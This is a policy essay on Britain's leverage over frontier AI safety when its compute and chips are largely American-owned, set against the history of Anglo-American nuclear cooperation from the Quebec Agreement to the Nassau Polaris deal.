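# What leverage a middle power keeps over frontier AI safety when its compute is foreign-owned: the case of Britain and the United States

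## What does Britain depend on, and what counts as leverage?

Britain is a middle power in artificial intelligence (AI). It has economic and diplomatic weight, but it cannot match the United States or China in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It plays an unusual part in making those models safe through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government that tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before their release. But American companies build most of these models and own most of the computers that run them. Britain is therefore the junior partner in the alliance, meaning that it depends more on American technology than the United States depends on British technology.

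A junior partner might hold any of three powers over a frontier model. Testing is the power to examine the model and report what it can do. Regulation is the power to set rules for the company behind it and to punish breaches. A veto is the power to stop the company from training, releasing or running the model. A partner can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, AISI can find a fault in a model and criticise the developer, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

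### Training, inference, weights and compute

Developers train a model by running computers through enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Using the finished model is called inference. Each time someone asks it a question, a computer applies the weights to the new input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model without asking its developer, while a customer who reaches it over the internet can use it only as long as the provider allows.

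Both stages need compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Governments pay it so much attention partly because they can control access to it. Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security* that algorithms and know-how spread easily, whereas compute is physical and has a narrow supply chain. Egan, who writes for an American think tank, wants the US government to use this, arguing that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world will have leverage over the rules for its use.

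### Five kinds of control over a data centre

A data centre on British soil can be a British asset in one respect but not in four others. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where a company has its headquarters from where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions that the report records in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection to a country is enough to establish that its government has control.

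*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at the universities of Oxford and Aalto, assesses sovereignty at three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the nationality of the companies that supply its chips. For Britain, it helps to also consider who operates the compute, since the operator may not be the owner, and which foreign laws may bind either of them.

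Several parties each have a different kind of control over a data centre. The host country controls planning permission and the electricity connection, and its courts and police have authority over the building. The owner decides whether to build, sell or close. The operator runs the machines and can cut off a customer within minutes. The owner's home government can give the owner orders that apply abroad. The chip supplier and the government that licenses its exports determine whether the site can expand or replace its hardware. Three sites show how these kinds of control combine.

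| | Isambard-AI, Bristol | Nscale's site at Loughton, as first planned | An Amazon data centre in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| Who owns it | A British university, with public money | Nscale, a British company | Amazon |
| Who operates it | The same university | Nscale, with Microsoft running its cloud service on the machines | Amazon |
| Whose law binds the owner | British | British, though American law binds Microsoft as the main tenant | American and British |
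| Who supplies the AI chips | Nvidia (American) | Nvidia | Nvidia and Amazon |

British control weakens from left to right, but the bottom row hardly changes. Even the publicly owned machine runs on American chips.

### What Britain has under each head

Isambard-AI is the most powerful of Britain's public AI machines. The University of Bristol opened it in July 2025. It cost the government about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, uses chips from Intel, another American company. The government wants to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, to 420 "AI exaflops". One exaflop is a billion billion simple operations a second.

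The research group Epoch AI estimates that the large American AI data centres it tracks hold the equivalent of 4.146 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the website *UK public-sector AI compute*. An Isambard-AI chip is roughly equivalent to one H100, so those sites have about 760 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. That is about 16,400 exaflops in the government's unit, and Britain's target for 2030 is about 2.6% of what the American sites already hold. The comparison is loose, since the American sites serve companies and their customers while Isambard-AI serves researchers, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

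Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Britain shares the remaining 18% or so with every other country. Ownership is just as concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owning 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. That 71% counts chips wherever they are located, so it includes some compute outside the United States.

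Britain has 602 data centres, more than any country except the United States, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The UK Has 602 Data Centres*. This count makes Britain look much stronger, but it gives a small server hall the same weight as a campus full of AI chips, and most data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 clusters of data centres among the leading cloud providers, of which only 132 had AI chips.

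Ordinary government computing still matters for leverage. The National Health Service, the Ministry of Defence, the tax authority, the police and the courts all rely on cloud services such as Amazon's. *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* quotes Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for computing, who calls this "an acute dependency" (Martin, 2026). Britain would thus enter a dispute with Washington over AI models while running many of its public services on American machines.

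Britain has chip design talent but little else in chips. The processor that accompanies each AI chip in Isambard-AI uses a design from Arm, which is based in Cambridge and has a Japanese majority owner. Stan (2026) reported in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was preparing in June 2026 to announce "strategic purchases" of hardware from British chip firms, partly to stop them leaving for the United States. The purchases could help a few young companies survive, but they do not offer a substitute for Nvidia within the next few years.

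### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain responded to its shortage of compute mainly by inviting American companies to build more of it in Britain. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of understanding. It covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, and aligned AI policy and standards (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Alongside the deal, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment, most of it in AI infrastructure. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* gives a much larger figure, $200 billion, close to the £150 billion of American investment across all sectors that the British government announced during the visit.

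Within three months, in December 2025, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Washington wanted Britain to change its rules on food imports, its online safety law and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood writes that by late October they had only partly revived the deal, with no agreement on the tax or online safety. The dispute has not stopped all cooperation, since the two governments reached a separate agreement on AI for defence in September, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*.

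Meanwhile some of the investors left. Kirkwood points to OpenAI, which pulled out in April 2026. Microsoft followed in October, abandoning a data centre in Loughton, Essex, that was to cost about £2 billion. Nscale was to fill it with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, over four times as many as Isambard-AI has. Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), but gave no reason. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) notes that the site was still waiting for a grid connection, reportedly not due until the 2030s.

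The pledges were corporate announcements, and the British government had no contract to enforce them. The deal also tied AI to unrelated disputes, which let Washington put pressure on Britain over its tax and internet laws by withholding cooperation on technology. Either side can in principle link issues this way, but doing so favours the side with more to withhold.

### How American law reaches machines in Britain

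A government can claim legal authority over a data centre on at least two grounds. The territorial principle covers what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle covers its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. An Amazon data centre in London falls under British authority because of its location and under American authority because Amazon is an American company, and international law doesn't make either claim cancel the other.

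*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often this happens by recording who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, so their projects were larger than average. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of value was 56%. The researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share may well be higher. The data stop in 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing power. The researchers also caution that a legal claim is only a "hook", and that whether it becomes control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

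The best-known American law of this type is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. The Act settled the dispute by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever the data is stored. In 2019 Britain became the first country to sign an agreement under the Act, and since 2022 British authorities have been able to send orders directly to American providers. Each country can therefore order data from the other's providers, although far more British data is held by American companies than the other way round.

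The CLOUD Act compels disclosure of data, but it does not let Washington order Amazon to switch off a British hospital's systems. The Labour MP Emily Darlington overstated its reach when she told Martin of a "weird law" under which American technology companies in effect all report to the United States. To switch off a service, the American government would have to use other instruments, such as sanctions. Martin recalls that when Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in 2025, officials there lost access to email accounts and had their bank accounts frozen. Microsoft has said that it never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the episode persuaded many European governments that the risk of being cut off was real.

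Export controls reach further still, because they apply to the chip itself, whoever owns it. These laws forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to foreigners without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI chips to most countries. Britain was among the 18 allies it exempted, and the Trump administration soon withdrew the rule, but as Egan observes, the rule signalled that Washington was able and willing to ration compute.

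A newer rule controls how foreigners use chips they can already buy. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from renting in third countries the best Nvidia chips, which they could not import. Washington now has a say in whom data centres in those countries serve. A British-owned company in Britain would need more than its own government's consent to rent Nvidia chips to a large Chinese developer. Few in London would want to defend that deal, but the same legal method would work for other customers and purposes. In June 2026 Washington had already used an export-control order to restrict Britain's own access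 to American AI.

American suppliers sell products meant to relieve unease about depending on them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI surveyed the "sovereign AI" packages of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence. A British firm may control access to the building and the data while the chips, software updates and model still come from the United States.

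### Foreign models as well as foreign machines

Britain would still lack a frontier model even if it owned far more compute, and a rough calculation shows how far off one is. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a now outdated model released in July 2025. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a large training run achieves perhaps 40% of that maximum. The whole machine therefore performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, repeating Grok 4's training would take more than seven years, even with no other users on the machine.

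The task does get easier with time, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months, according to research Egan cites. On that trend, work that would take seven years now would take about eleven months if it began two years, or three halvings, later. Public machines could therefore give Britain a model some years behind the best. They could also run any foreign model whose developer publishes the weights. Either would be a useful fallback for public services but would not help much with safety at the frontier, because the most dangerous abilities appear first in the newest models, and American companies keep those models' weights private.

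Besides compute, a frontier developer needs experienced researchers, data, and a business large enough to pay for the next training run. London produced such a company, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for a reported $400 million. Many of its researchers still work in London, but its American parent owns the weights of its models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute that has gone into frontier training. Illingworth traced the owners of 67 of the 81 products in a ranking of the most-used consumer AI tools and found that 36 had American owners, 18 had Chinese owners and none had British owners.

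CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats AI sovereignty as something a state can have in some layers of the technology while relying on foreigners in others. That seems the right way to look at Britain's case, provided one asks which layer is needed for a given power. To test a model, AISI needs access to it, not a national supercomputer the size of Microsoft's, and more British chips would not secure that access if the developer refused.

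### When does dependence give the other side power?

Depending on a country for imports does not always give that country leverage. Britain depends on imported coffee, but no coffee exporter dictates British policy. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade gives a state influence because the state could interrupt it, and it gives the most influence when the interruption would hurt the partner badly and the partner would struggle to replace the trade. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

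Political scientists call this pattern asymmetric interdependence. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) refined the idea by separating sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has done what it can. If Amazon alone withdrew its cloud services from Britain, the immediate damage would be severe, but public bodies could move to Microsoft or Google over a few years. Britain is therefore sensitive to Amazon's decisions but only moderately vulnerable to them. If the American government ordered all three companies to leave, Britain would have no provider of comparable size to turn to. Britain is therefore most vulnerable to the American government, and buying from several American suppliers does not reduce that vulnerability.

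Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). American AI policy can do both. The CLOUD Act lets American investigators obtain data held by American providers, and the chip rules let the government cut off supply.

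We can draw a working test for leverage from this literature. Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct because refusing would leave that party worse off than conceding. A junior partner's threat produces leverage only if it meets two conditions.

- It is effective if the senior partner's loss from the threatened act, *L*, is greater than the senior partner's cost of conceding, *C*. In symbols, *L* > *C*.
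- It is credible if the junior partner's own loss from carrying out the threat, *l*, is less than what it stands to gain, *g*. In symbols, *l* < *g*.

The conditions interact because the senior partner rarely knows for certain whether the junior partner will carry out its threat. If it puts the chance at *p*, it has reason to concede only when *p* × *L* > *C*. For example, if a refusal would cost Washington £10 billion and conceding would cost it £2 billion, Washington should concede only if it thinks the chance is better than one in five. If carrying out the threat would ruin the junior partner, *p* falls towards zero, and even a very large *L* gives the junior partner no leverage.

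The same test applies to the Digital Services Tax, but here the United States makes the threat. The tax raises roughly £800 million a year. Washington has threatened tariffs of 100% on countries with such taxes, and Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year, so conceding looks far cheaper than refusing. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that London signalled in August 2026 that it might reconsider the tax, after American officials insisted that the threat was "not a bluff". Yet the first Trump administration made a similar threat in 2020, and the tax was still in place as of late October 2026. Tariffs also hurt American importers, which gives London reason to doubt that the full threat would take effect, and a much weaker party can hold out for years when *p* is low enough.

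A British threat to expel American cloud companies unless they submit their models to British tests would probably fail on both counts. The companies would lose one mid-sized market, while British hospitals and courts would lose the systems they work on. Just Security's critique of the Tech Prosperity Deal argues that Britain nevertheless negotiated from relative strength, given its researchers, universities and health data. These are real attractions, but some are easier to use as leverage than others. The government can refuse access to a public health dataset, but it cannot easily stop researchers from taking jobs in San Francisco.

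Farrell told Martin in an interview that smaller powers should build alternative sources of supply wherever possible and look for counter-leverage. In terms of the test, alternative supply makes the junior partner's threats more credible by lowering its own loss, while counter-leverage makes them more effective by raising the senior partner's loss. The usual model for counter-leverage is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. Howl compares its position to control of the Strait of Hormuz. Even so, the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China in 2023 after pressure from Washington. The machines contain essential American parts, so if the Netherlands had cut off American access to the machines, it would have risked the United States cutting off those parts in return.

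## How did Britain lose and regain its say over the atomic bomb?

From August 1943 to January 1948, Britain had a written promise from the United States that it would not use the atomic bomb against any other country without British consent. Britain gave up this veto when it had no bomb of its own and badly needed American economic aid. Ten years later it regained access to American nuclear secrets, but not the veto.

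### A head start that did not last

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Earlier estimates had put the amount in tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. A government committee code-named MAUD checked the idea and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The following month Churchill approved a secret project, code-named Tube Alloys, to build one (International Churchill Society, 2020). American scientists had moved more slowly, and the MAUD report helped persuade them, and then President Roosevelt, to make a full-scale effort. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, judged in *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964) that without the committee's work the war might well have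 ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb.

In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British government took about two months to answer and avoided close collaboration, partly because it doubted that the Americans could keep a secret. During 1942 the US Army took charge of the American project and began building plants on a scale that Britain could not afford in wartime. Britain's knowledge might have secured it an equal partnership in 1941, but little more than a year later the Americans needed British help much less, and in January 1943 they cut off most of the information they had been sharing.

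### The promise made at Quebec

Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation on the bomb at a conference in Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) they promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and not to give third parties information about it except by mutual consent. Churchill's main concession was a fourth clause that let the US president decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits after the war, because the United States was bearing far more of the expense.

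The agreement also created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists working on the same problem in the two countries could exchange information fully, but engineers designing or running large plants could do so only under special arrangements that the committee had approved. Britain had no such plants, so after the war it would most need the knowledge of how to design and run them.

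Very few people knew of the agreement. Roosevelt never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Herbert Morrison, a former minister in Churchill's wartime coalition, told the Commons that the British War Cabinet had not known of it either, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament.

Britain used its power of consent only once, to approve the use of the bomb against Japan. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test of a bomb, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee at the Pentagon that his government agreed. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that the committee took note, and they mention no British conditions about targets or timing. John Simpson (2013), in *Deterrence, Disarmament, Non-Proliferation and UK Trident*, describes the decisions to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki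 as joint ones, "formally at least".

Britain was also at war with Japan and had no wish to refuse, so the clause was never really tested. If Britain had refused, the Americans would still have had the bombs, the aircraft and the crews. Britain could have protested and recalled its scientists, who had by then done most of their work, but it could not have stopped the bombing.

### Congress ends the exchange

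In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it, according to the US State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944). After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which was filed among his naval aide's papers.

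In November 1945 President Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a fresh promise of "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history by R. Gordon Arneson, describes the telegrams that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its wartime project to help the American one and was now entitled to American help with its reactors. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also worried that the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register, and so publish, any new agreement.

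Congress then decided the matter for them. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill in December 1945 to put atomic energy under civilian control. While Congress was debating it, Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the wartime project, for passing secrets to Moscow. Truman signed the bill in August 1946. Section 10 of the McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, barred exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were in place. The Act also placed weapons data under tight secrecy, with penalties up to death, and made no exception for Britain.

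Churchill believed that Congress had passed the McMahon Act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. He told the Commons in April 1954 that he had shown McMahon the agreement two years earlier and that the senator had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard (1954) misspells the name). McMahon had died by then, so the only source for the remark was Churchill, who wanted Congress to relax the law. McMahon was more cautious in a public statement that Churchill also read out. He confirmed that his committee had not known of the wartime agreements when it framed the law, but said only that Americans might now consider "rethinking the entire situation".

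There is good reason to doubt that disclosure would have saved the exchange. When Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, two Republican senators who had sat on McMahon's committee, learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947, they wanted to end it. The secrecy did harm Britain, because nobody in Congress had approved the agreement or felt bound by it, but an open debate in 1946 might have ended the consent clause two years sooner.

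### Trading uranium in 1948

By then Britain did have uranium that Washington wanted. Most of the West's supply came from the Belgian Congo, and since 1944 the British and American governments had bought it through a joint agency. All of it went to the American project during the war, but from July 1946 the two governments split new supplies equally. The small British programme used little, so ore piled up in Britain while the American bomb factories ran short.

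*Memorandum of Conversation*, US defence secretary Forrestal's note of a meeting in November 1947, records Senator Vandenberg asking whether America could demand strategic materials in return for aid under the Marshall Plan, its programme to rebuild Europe. Vandenberg added that he would feel obliged to propose conditions on aid to Britain if talks did not achieve the administration's aims, which included scrapping the consent clause and moving most of the British stockpile to North America.

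The State Department refused to make that threat itself. Robert Lovett, its second most senior official, told colleagues that no British government could be expected to sell uranium for a sum that would do so little to ease its financial crisis, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). But in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, Lovett (1947) asked George Marshall to explain to Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, that the talks were urgent because the issue might otherwise enter Congress's debate on European aid.

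On 7 January 1948 the three governments recorded a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, in the committee's minutes. Calling it that meant the administration did not have to take it to the Senate. The arrangement cancelled most of the wartime agreements, including the consent clause and the clause that had let the president limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy.

Under the agreement, the United States would receive all the ore produced in the Congo for two years, and could draw on the British stockpile if that was not enough. Britain had about 3,200 tons and was allowed 2,030: 600 to load two reactors, 770 in processing and 660 in reserve. That left about 1,170 tons to spare, less than half of what the American programme needed in a year, so the Congo's future output was a bigger concession than the stockpile. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told the senators that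 some of the Commission's operations would have had to close without the deal.

Britain gained a smaller but secure supply of ore, freedom to develop nuclear power, and exchanges of information in nine fields, as far as American law allowed. These fields included radiation safety, ore processing and the detection of distant explosions, but not how to make a bomb. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, assured Congress that "we stand to learn more than we give". He was defending the deal to sceptical senators and had reason to make it sound one-sided, but Arneson supported his claim in a history written for colleagues some years later, reporting that the United States consistently obtained most of the available ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

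Lovett also told Congress that the British had arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile. He said they changed their minds after hearing that a shortage of American bombs would leave the whole West less secure. That argument must have mattered in London, which relied on those bombs for protection against the Soviet Union. The Marshall Plan must have mattered too, although Attlee later denied that he had traded military rights for commercial ones. The British clearly hoped that goodwill would eventually bring them more information, and the consent clause was of little use to them because they could not enforce it.

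The British threat was effective because a refusal to ship ore would have hurt the United States badly. But it was not very credible, because Britain could not risk a quarrel with Congress over aid. The McMahon Act also barred Lovett from granting what Britain most wanted. Britain's control over ore was losing value too, because under the same deal it helped to find new sources of uranium, and by the late 1950s mines in the United States, Canada and South Africa had ended the shortage.

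Britain had already lost the consent clause when Truman told reporters in November 1950, during the Korean War, that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a promise of consultation. Truman gave him a verbal assurance but refused to put it in writing, and in their joint statement he expressed only a desire to keep the prime minister informed. Even the old clause might not have helped for long. When Churchill published it in 1954, both the White House and Truman said it had never covered the hydrogen bomb, as the MP Tony Benn pointed out in Hansard (1954).

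### Britain builds its own

In January 1947, Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Regaining American cooperation was one of several purposes. According to Michael Perrin, an official at an earlier meeting on the programme, Bevin had said there that he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to by an American counterpart as he had just been. Gowing's later volumes, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), describe the decision as almost instinctive for a country that still thought of itself as a great power.

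The two governments came close to merging their programmes in 1949, but the talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on both countries' bombs, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, one of the British secretaries to the Combined Policy Committee when it agreed the *modus vivendi*, was also a Soviet agent and fled to Moscow in 1951. Each case strengthened the argument in Congress for keeping secrets from Britain.

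Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Less than a month later, the United States tested a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful. Britain's bomb got its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy. The cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954.

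| Date | Test | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1952 | Hurricane, Australia | 25 kilotons | First British atomic bomb |
| 15 May 1957 | Grapple 1, Pacific | 300 kilotons | Hydrogen design, well short of its one-megaton target |
| 31 May 1957 | Grapple 2, Pacific | 720 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 19 June 1957 | Grapple 3, Pacific | 200 kilotons | Revised hydrogen design, weaker still |
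| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X, Pacific | 1.8 megatons | First fully successful hydrogen bomb |
| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y, Pacific | 3 megatons | Largest British test |

Britain's 1952 test proved that it could build a bomb, but did not win it access to American nuclear secrets. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that he had been astonished by facts about the American hydrogen bomb in a congressman's published speech, and that Britain had "no means of compelling" the Americans to share their secrets. Congress loosened the law a little that year. The agreement that followed allowed some exchange of information but no transfer of weapons or nuclear material (FCDO, 1955).

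### Sputnik and the return of cooperation

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower within days, proposing that the allies pool their efforts. They met in Washington, and on 25 October Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain tested its first fully successful hydrogen bomb two weeks later.

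Simpson treats the British tests of May 1957 and Sputnik together as the "final push" that convinced Congress. He describes the tests as megaton-class, but the yields in the table are lower. The tests may still have influenced Washington, because the British government let the press report them as hydrogen bombs and American officials could see that Britain was at least close to having one. But it is hard to attribute Eisenhower's promise to a successful megaton test, because Britain had not yet carried one out.

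Washington had other reasons to cooperate. The administration told Congress that cooperation would strengthen NATO, the Western military alliance, and help Britain keep up its conventional forces. Eisenhower and Macmillan both wanted to mend relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington had forced Britain to abandon an invasion of Egypt. Britain was also letting the Americans base nuclear bombers on its soil. Eisenhower hoped for an agreement with Moscow to stop nuclear tests, and Macmillan was reluctant to join one until the Americans could supply the data that Britain would otherwise need to gather by testing. Historians therefore describe a gradual process. Timothy Botti's *The Long Wait* (1987) follows the partial agreements that came before 1958, and John Baylis, in a 2008 article, presents the final one as the result of a British search for "nuclear interdependence".

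British capability mattered most in Congress. The law that Eisenhower signed in July 1958 allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The committee responsible for the bill explained that theoretical knowledge and a few tests would not be enough, and Britain was the only ally that qualified.

### What the 1958 agreement allows

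The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The full text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959). The agreement's main articles divide the power to decide as follows.

| Subject | Terms | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Defence plans, training, enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors (Article II A) | The two sides exchange secret information | Both, jointly |
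| Weapon design and manufacture (Article II B) | Each side provides what the other needs to improve its weapons | The side that provides it, after consultation |
| Submarine reactor (Article III) | The United States sells Britain one complete plant and supplies fuel for ten years | The United States sets the terms |
| Finished weapons (Article V) | Neither side transfers any | No discretion under this agreement |
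| Sharing with other countries (Article VII) | The recipient needs permission, unless the supplier has already shared the same information with that country | The side that supplied it |

Under Article I, each side cooperates in any of these ways only if it judges that doing so will help its own security without "unreasonable risk", and only while both contribute substantially to their common defence. Article XII let either side end the exchange of information after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, by giving a year's notice. A 1959 amendment added trade in nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts of weapons.

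The agreement gave Britain far more useful knowledge than the Quebec Agreement had. But the Americans kept the right to decide which designs to share, and no article required them to seek British consent before using a bomb.

### Did capability buy access?

The first exchanges are the best evidence that Britain's own weapons work helped it get more from the Americans. In August 1958 American scientists described nine of their weapon designs, and the British described seven of theirs. Macmillan noted in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving and had found some of the British work new to them. Under Article II B the Americans had to decide case by case what was worth sharing, so a country with nothing to show would have received less.

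France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but the United States never offered it a treaty comparable to Britain's. By 1968 President de Gaulle had pulled French forces out of NATO's military command. The French case suggests that a country needed close political ties as well as the nuclear capability that the "substantial progress" rule required. Sputnik best explains why Congress acted in 1958 and not in 1953. Without that shock, Britain might have had to keep waiting even after it had a hydrogen bomb.

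Britain's place in the exchange required heavy spending and put people at risk. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the project, largely without Parliament's knowledge. By 1954 the atomic department's annual budget was £53 million, as The Spectator (1954) reported. More than 20,000 British servicemen took part in the tests, and fallout contaminated Aboriginal land in Australia. In October 1957 a reactor making bomb materials at Windscale caught fire and spread radioactivity across northern England. Macmillan suppressed the full report because he feared it would turn Congress against cooperation.

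Britain then set aside its own costly hydrogen bomb designs and built a version of an American warhead, the Mark 28, because that was quicker and cheaper. Within a few years it was also buying American missiles.

Building a rival frontier model is an even less promising route to influence over AI, since Britain's public computers are far too small to train one. AISI is more like the MAUD committee in 1941, with expertise that a larger partner wants but could in time develop itself. Britain's mistake then was to put off agreeing terms until the Americans no longer needed its help.

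## How independent is a nuclear deterrent built on American missiles?

Britain can fire its nuclear missiles without American permission, but it cannot build, maintain or replace them without American help. It therefore has operational independence but not procurement independence. The House of Commons Defence Committee (2006) drew much the same distinction, observing that France had paid significantly more for both kinds, while Britain had settled for the cheaper operational kind. Britain made that choice in 1962, after President Kennedy cancelled the Skybolt missile.

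### Skybolt and the bargain at Nassau

By 1960 British bombers were becoming less able to get past Soviet air defences. The government had just cancelled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile, because a Soviet strike could destroy it at its fixed launch site before the crew had fuelled it. President Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain a replacement, Skybolt, which bombers could release about a thousand miles from their targets. The future of the British force depended on an American weapon that was still in development.

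In late 1962, President Kennedy decided to cancel Skybolt, a missile that was behind schedule and over budget and had failed its first five test flights. Britain, unlike the United States, had no other missiles to rely on. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan met that December at Nassau in the Bahamas. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* records that Kennedy offered to finish developing Skybolt jointly, with each country paying half the remaining cost, or to let Britain take Hound Dog, an American cruise missile. Macmillan turned down both and asked for Polaris, the missile carried by American submarines.

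Some of Kennedy's advisers opposed the sale because they wanted fewer independent nuclear forces in Europe. Macmillan had little to threaten the Americans with, but he warned that his government might fall if he went home with nothing, and that a less friendly one might follow. The warning was credible because it could come true without Macmillan doing anything. It worked because selling a missile already in production would hurt Kennedy far less than losing a friendly government in London.

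Under the Nassau Agreement, the United States would supply Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. In return, Macmillan assigned the force to NATO, agreed to aim it according to NATO's plans, and promised to work towards a multilateral NATO nuclear force. The multilateral force was never created, but the assignment to NATO still stands. Macmillan kept one exception for cases where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake, and no ally has to agree with that decision.

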